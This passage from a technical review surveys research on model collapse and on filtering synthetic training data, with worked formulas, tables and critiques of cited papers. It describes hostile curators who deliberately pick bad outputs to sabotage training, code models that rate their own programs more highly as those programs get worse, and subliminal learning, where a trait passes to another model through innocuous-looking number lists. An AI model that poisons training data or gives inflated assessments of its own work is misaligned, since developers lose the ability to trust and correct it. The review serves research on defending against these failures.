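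$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

An output becomes rarer when the reward that dislikes it applies, but it can recover when the other one does.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, and every rater has the same reward gap $\Delta$ between the two. If the gap is large enough for B to survive, A's share settles at

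$$q + \frac{2q - 1}{e^{\Delta} - 1}$$

where $q = 0.6$. Otherwise A takes over completely.

| Reward gap | How often raters pick their own favourite from a pair | A's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 72% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 61% |

The minority's style survives only if the gap exceeds $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A smaller minority needs a stronger preference.

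The same raters can preserve variety or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether training averages their preferences before selecting outputs. With a gap of 2, the raters together choose A in about 58% of pairs. A's share of outputs rises from 50% to 99% in 15 rounds if a single reward model learns from the pooled choices and does all the selecting, but settles at 63% if individual raters select directly. An AI judge could also help preserve variety by alternating between instructions that represent different tastes. Constitutional AI drew different principles for different comparisons, but then trained one reward model on all the results, so it probably lost much of this benefit.

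Falahati and colleagues' general theorem assumes that the starting model can produce two separate groups of near-best outputs, each strongly preferred under one reward and not the other. The theorem also assumes that all other outputs lose probability in every round, which rules out compromise outputs that score fairly well under both rewards. Under these conditions, both groups survive, and their shares approach $q$ and $1-q$ as the preferences become more distinct. In the simplest case, this division is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise between parties with unequal influence.

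They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards that each favoured one class. The table converts their entropy figures into the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy.

| Preferences used for selection | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, chosen 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 |
| Two, chosen 40% and 60% of the time | 2.2 |
| Two, chosen equally often | 3.0 |
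| Three, equally often | 3.9 |
| Four, equally often | 5.3 |
| Five, equally often | 5.4 |

The original data had ten classes, so even five preferences preserved only about half of the variety. A 30:70 split preserved almost none, which agrees with the finding that small minorities need strong preferences. In a text experiment with GPT-2, two rewards favoured different answer lengths, and answers stayed more varied in length when the target lengths were further apart. In a simpler simulation, the model's output converged on a compromise when the two ideals were close together.

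The paper calls this method "a theoretically sound alternative to human oversight" when human data are scarce. The theorem doesn't fully support that claim, because it covers the variety of preferences but not whether they are good. For example, a panel of AI judges with different tastes but the same factual misconception would preserve answers that differ in style but repeat the same error.

### Selection by two parties in turn

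Outcomes differ when every output must pass two selections. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model's owner selects training data, the public selects from the new model's output, and the public's selections join the pool for the next round. It assumes fixed rewards, exact training and an original dataset whose share of the pool shrinks towards zero.

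The model narrows to the favourites that the owner and the public share, whether those are all of their favourites or only some. If they share none, it narrows to the owner's favourites, and the public's preferences only determine which of those remain.

The owner's advantage seems to depend on the simplifying assumption that the next model copies the distribution after the owner's selection but before the public's. If both selections shaped the next model equally, their rewards would add. Suppose the owner gives outputs A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, while the public gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. B would win with a total of 1.8, although neither side ranks it first. The owner's advantage is therefore less certain than the loss of variety, which occurs either way.

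The paper also proves that when the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone prefers, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model.

### Unreliable or hostile selectors

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a rival company that pays people to pick bad outputs. If a fraction $\phi$ of selections follow a different reward $\tilde{r}$, then with many candidates the average of $e^r$ changes in one round by

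$$(1 - \phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde{r}})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde{r}}]}$$

The first term is the improvement from honest selectors. The second, a covariance term, is positive if the hostile selectors' choices tend to agree with real preferences and negative if they tend to conflict. The model still improves if the covariance is positive, but may stall or get worse if it is negative. Wei and Zhang show that adding original data is not a sufficient defence.

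The formula also applies when a flawed AI judge makes some of the selections. A judge that favours long answers can agree with people at first, when longer answers are usually more complete. After several rounds, most answers may already be complete, and the judge then favours padding. The covariance can therefore turn negative even if the judge hasn't changed, so a developer should check how well the judge agrees with people on the current model's answers.

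This update has the same form as alternating between two preferences. A method that protects a minority's preferences will also protect a saboteur's, so the developer has to decide which ones deserve protection.

### When better selection for one model backfires

When a single model trains on its own output, selecting more of the data by accurate human preferences raises the average reward. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. They prove that both models converge if each round contains enough real data, assuming a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. They also calculate how the final models change when one of them receives more human-selected data.

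Suppose human-selected data make a text model's answers one point more helpful but one point less clear. Another model learns from those answers, and its output goes into the text model's training set. Each point of clarity lost in one round then lowers clarity by another half point and helpfulness by 0.9 points in the next. Clarity eventually settles two points lower. Helpfulness gains one point from the selected data but loses 1.8 through the feedback, so it ends 0.8 points lower than before.

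The paper has a similar example with a text model and an image model, but its numbers don't satisfy the condition for convergence. Each cycle multiplies part of the deviation by about −1.6, so the models would swing further and further from the predicted end point. The milder numbers above do converge, so the effect is possible.

In the paper's simulation with bell curves, stronger links between the models reversed the benefit for the second model but not for the one that received the selected data. The researchers also tested pairs of image generators, one selected for warm colours and the other for cool ones, and two small Qwen models that summarised and paraphrased text. More selection did not always improve these models either. The tests used reward functions in place of people, so they show how the feedback works but not how often human selection backfires in practice.

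## Filtering and checking synthetic data

Repeated selection narrows what a model produces, but selection can also remove errors. A developer can generate many synthetic answers and train only on those that pass a check. The check might be a set of software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a stronger model or a person.

A check can add information because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 do. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in a small Transformer trained to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. It could often produce an answer that accurate when it generated 50 candidates, but the probabilities it assigned to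 them were a poor guide to which one was good. At least one candidate was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, while the candidate with the highest probability was within 1% for only 19.2%.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measure, the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$, and let $f_g$ be the distribution of answers that remain after a checker $g$ has filtered them. The gap is

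$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass, so filtering raises the share of right answers from 40% to 67%.

The gap is zero if the checker passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. It is also zero if the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, since there is nothing to choose between. If the checker passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap is negative.

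*Mind the Gap* measures how much accuracy improves when Qwen, Llama and Yi models filter their own answers to mathematics problems. This gain, called the generation-verification gap, was zero or negative for Llama 2 7B and two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters under nearly every method of checking, even though these models solved some of the problems. Larger models had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before scoring an answer. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank as the model writing the answers improved.

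When models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved themselves, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. One likely reason is that training removes the mistakes a checker can detect and leaves those it can't. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which self-checking failed are weak evidence about current models.

### How accurate a check must be

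Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate a checker must be when every question has two possible labels. Let $p$ be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the checker passes a right label, and $\psi$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. Right labels make up $(1-p)\phi$ of the original set after filtering, and wrong labels make up $p\psi$. The right ones are in the majority if

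$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

The researchers prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the filtered labels is always right if $p$ is below the breakdown point $p_*$ and always wrong if it is above. Without a check, the breakdown point is 50%. The example checker raises it to 75%, so it can make up for a generator that is wrong 60% of the time. A stricter checker that passes 9% of right labels and 3% of wrong ones has the same breakdown point, but the developer must generate ten times as many labels to keep the same number.

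In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that this theory treats the generator's mistakes as random noise. If the generator and the checker share a misconception about one kind of question, most of the labels the checker accepts for those questions can be wrong even though the overall figures look safe.

Feng and colleagues tested the theory by training new Transformers on up to 10 million synthetic eigenvalue answers, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. Without a check, the new models did worse than the generator. A perfect check nearly doubled their accuracy. The researchers then let some wrong answers through at random. With 10 million answers, the new model still beat the generator when the breakdown point was above about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping every right answer and up to 54% of wrong ones. The theory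 was too pessimistic here, since it requires a breakdown point above the generator's error rate of about 0.80. The right answers may not need a majority because wrong eigenvalues can take many different values.

They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a news summarization dataset, had it summarise all 307,000 training articles, and compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

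- Keeping the eighth that shared the most words with the human-written summaries produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. This check needs a human summary of every article, so it doesn't save any human labels.
- Keeping the summaries in which Llama 2 was most confident produced a model that beat the generator.
- Keeping the summaries that a fine-tuned Llama 3 found most likely worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself.

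A model that generates better text is therefore not always better at checking text. The gain from Llama 2's own selection doesn't prove that it could pick out its best answers. It chose between summaries of different articles, most of which were new to it, and Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to these new articles.

### A biased checker over many rounds

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a developer repeats the filtering with an imperfect checker. They again used linear regression, with weights $\theta$. The checker has its own idea of the right weights, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic label if it is close enough to what those weights predict. After $k$ rounds, the model's weights $\theta_k$ satisfy

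$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2\right] \le \rho^{2k}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2\right] + \text{sampling noise}$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted labels keeps growing from round to round, the noise fades and the model converges to $\theta_c$, even if $\theta_c$ is wrong.

Suppose the true value of a weight is 10, the model starts at 7 and the checker's estimate is 11. If each round halves the distance to the checker's estimate, the model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. The model still ends up better than it began, because the checker's error is smaller than the model's original error. If the checker's estimate were 14, the model would end up worse, with a final error of 4.

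A stricter checker makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Stopping after two rounds would be ideal in the example, but the developer would need some accurate labels to know when to stop.

The researchers tested filtering on a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a checker kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, the generator became almost as good as one trained on all 60,000, with an error score of 21.2 compared with 17.6. Checkers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains or let the generator get worse. Without a checker, quality fell sharply. The new information came from the real images used to train the checker but not the generator.

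In a language experiment, the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 was trained for 15 rounds on those of its own summaries that were closest to human reference summaries. Its score rose and then levelled off. Without this filter, the model stayed near its starting score. Because the filter used human references, the experiment doesn't test whether a language model converges to the errors of a biased judge. The direct evidence for that prediction comes from the regression model.

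### Five rounds of training on generated code

In the most discouraging experiment on checking, every model got much worse under every policy. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on their own programs. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They compared five policies:

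- **No review:** Accept every program.
- **Compile:** Accept a program if Python can compile it.
- **Quality rules:** Accept a program if it has at least 50 tokens and its repetition rate is no more than 30%.
- **Confidence:** Have the model write 20,000 programs and keep the quarter that it finds most predictable.
- **Self-rating:** Have the model write 20,000 programs and keep the quarter for which it most strongly prefers the label "good" to "bad".

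The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, before training and after the fifth round.

| Model and test | Start | No review | Compile | Quality rules | Confidence | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
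| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama 7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

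No policy was best on both benchmarks. On HumanEval+, self-rating had the highest average, at 12.7%, compared with 8.9% without review. On MBPP+, the average was highest without review, at 12.2%, and lowest with the compile check, at 8.1%.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The paper describes sampling 200 programs per problem, but every score corresponds to a whole number of problems, as if each model had attempted each problem once. If so, SantaCoder solved 12 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems after training without review and 17 after training with self-rating. The declines from the starting scores are far too large to be due to chance.

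### Why the outside review wasn't enough

No person examined the programs and no software tests checked whether they worked, although Song and colleagues call the compile check and the quality rules "human-style" review. A program that should return the largest number in a list but returns the smallest would pass the compile check. The minimum length could also exclude short, correct programs.

The compile check also rejected few programs. By the fifth round, about 90% of the programs from the Qwen model trained under this policy passed it. If 10% of the programs were correct and all of those compiled, the check would raise the share of correct programs only to about 11%. Its breakdown point would then be 53%, barely better than with no check.

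The paper reports that the compile check raised the share of programs that passed an execution test from about 35% to 89%, but these figures count programs that stopped because a software package was missing as passes. Among 500 programs sampled after ten rounds with the check, 78% stopped for this reason and 11% ran without an error. The figures don't show whether any of the 78% would have worked with the right packages installed.

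Filtering also can't prevent harm from the fine-tuning itself. Without review, more than half of the average drop in score on both tests occurred in the first round, before errors could build up over several rounds. Training losses were often around 0.04, so the models gave a typical token a probability of about 96%, possibly because the programs were very repetitive or the models had memorised them. Song and colleagues don't report training the models the same way on human-written programs, so forgetting or overtraining could account for much of the decline.

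In one further run, 5% of each round's data was fresh, verified programs. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with only filtered synthetic programs and 36% with unfiltered ones. Each setup was run only once, so these results can't establish that the fresh programs did harm, but the fresh programs clearly didn't prevent the decline.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable repeated training needs a check from outside the model. Their theory supports part of this. If $p(c)$ is the probability that the model writes program $c$ and $r(c)$ is the probability that the check accepts it, the accepted programs have probabilities proportional to $p(c)\,r(c)$. A check that accepts every program with the same probability therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. This happens when the model checks its own programs and accepts them all, but also when the check is a compiler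 and nearly every program compiles.

The experiment doesn't show that outside review works better than self-review, since self-rating produced the best HumanEval+ score in three of the four models. The paper reports that the models rated their own programs higher as correctness fell. This didn't loosen the selection, because the self-rating policy always kept the top-rated quarter. To test whether a strong outside check can prevent the decline, researchers would need to run the programs against tests of what they are supposed to do.

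### Fluent answers with wrong facts

Checks of form are also a poor guide to whether a model is still factually accurate. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on Wikipedia text, replacing 25%, 50% or 100% of the text with the previous model's continuations. They tested each new model on 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions.

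With 25% or 50% synthetic text, the models began to give wrong answers while keeping the requested format and high confidence. On a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, the original model in the 25% run correctly chose territorial expansion with 99.9% probability, but by the sixth round the model chose escape from oppression with 93.6% probability. A check for fluent, confident answers in the right format would have passed many of the wrong answers in these runs. With 100% synthetic text, the models soon stopped following instructions and eventually produced gibberish.

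Automatic checks of content can also fail. Keisha and colleagues used a language model to measure whether the answers followed logically from the correct ones. In the 100% run, this score rose late in training because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

The researchers distinguish this "knowledge collapse" from forgetting, but they did not repeat the experiment with only human-written text. Repeated fine-tuning on encyclopedia passages could have weakened the model's ability to answer questions even without synthetic data.

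Their remedy was to train on text about the subject they wanted to preserve. When they trained only on passages about world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.84 for general text. Over 15 rounds, that is about one point instead of 13. The benefit looks large, but the paper's reported "15×" improvement is imprecise because one point on a 100-question test is a single question. A developer would also have to choose the subjects in advance, and the paper doesn't report what happened to the other four subjects.

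### Ignoring confident predictions

A developer can also leave the data unfiltered and change how the model learns from it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. They therefore ignore every token that the model already predicts with high confidence. If $p$ is the model's probability for the token in the training text, the loss becomes

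$$L(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

With a threshold $\gamma$ of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.95 does not contribute to training, while a token with a probability of 0.3 still contributes its full loss of 1.2. The threshold is meant to keep the model from assigning ever higher probabilities to tokens it already favors.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B in six stages, the first on human text only. At each later stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added a new batch of human text the same size as the first, so the human share fell from 100% to about 17%. The table shows the average score on tests of grammar, everyday reasoning and facts from the Wikipedia training text.

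| Model and loss | First stage | Sixth stage | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary loss | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 |
| Llama, truncated loss | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 |
| Gemma, ordinary loss | 67.6% | 60.6% | 7.0 |
| Gemma, truncated loss | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 |

The truncated loss gave better scores at both stages, but they declined at least as much. It was already ahead after training on human text alone, so these averages don't show that it protects against model collapse.

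Better evidence comes from questions about the first batch of text, which the models rewrote at every stage. With the ordinary loss, Llama's accuracy on these questions fell below 75% between the first and second rounds of rewriting. The truncated loss delayed this drop to about three rounds but did not prevent it. The paper gives the delay as a factor of 2.3 in one place and 1.7 in another.

The method is also sensitive to the threshold. In a simulation with bell curves, a threshold of 0.85 greatly slowed the loss of variance, but with 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The method doesn't check whether a token is correct, so it can't fix a consistent error in the labels.

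### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a perfect check of each example's content can miss something the dataset teaches as a whole. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentioned cats, but another model fine-tuned only on these numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal.

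"Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) reports that a model trained on number sequences generated by a model that likes cats can come to like cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in Gemma 3 4B. A filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing from this data, and a person reading the numbers would have no reason to reject any of them. Inspecting the output of an AI judge or teacher may therefore not be enough to keep an unwanted trait out of a model trained on that output.

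It is unclear how common the problem is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A developer can look for such traits by testing the trained model on unrelated questions, but this only detects traits that the tests cover.

### Comparing the remedies

The table also includes three remedies from earlier sections: accumulating data, showing human-labelled examples to LLM labellers, and cleaning a small model's revisions. Only the last two involve preference pairs. Their experiments did not repeat the training loop, so they provide no evidence about long-term decline.

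| Remedy | What it needs | What researchers tested it on | Effect on decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answers close to a known correct one (Feng and colleagues) | A correct or human-written answer to every prompt | Matrix problems and Llama 2 7B summaries, one round | Prevented it |
| Repeated filtering by a well-informed checker (Yi and colleagues) | A checker that has information the model lacks | Digit images for 40 rounds, a 135-million-parameter language model for 15 | Prevented it; gains levelled off |
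| Compile check or quality rules (Song and colleagues) | A compiler or fixed rules | Four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, five rounds | Didn't prevent or consistently slow it |
| Self-rating (Song and colleagues) | Nothing from outside the model | The same four models | Slowed it on one test, but not consistently on the other |
| Add 5% fresh, verified programs (Song and colleagues) | A steady supply of correct programs | One run of five rounds | No benefit |
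| Ignore confident tokens (Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues) | A well-chosen threshold | Two 1-billion-parameter models, six stages | Delayed the loss of early facts; average scores fell just as much |
| Train on text about one subject (Keisha and colleagues) | Knowing which subject to protect | Gemma 3 1B, 15 rounds | Slowed it in that subject |
| Accumulate data (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | The original data and a growing training budget | Language models of up to 126 million parameters | Prevented a rise in average loss |
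| Show human-labelled examples to LLM labellers (Liu and colleagues) | Similar pairs that people have labelled | Preference data for reward models, no loop | Not tested; labels improved |
| Clean revisions and answer pairs (Zhang) | A stronger model to edit the text | Llama 3 8B, one round | Unknown |
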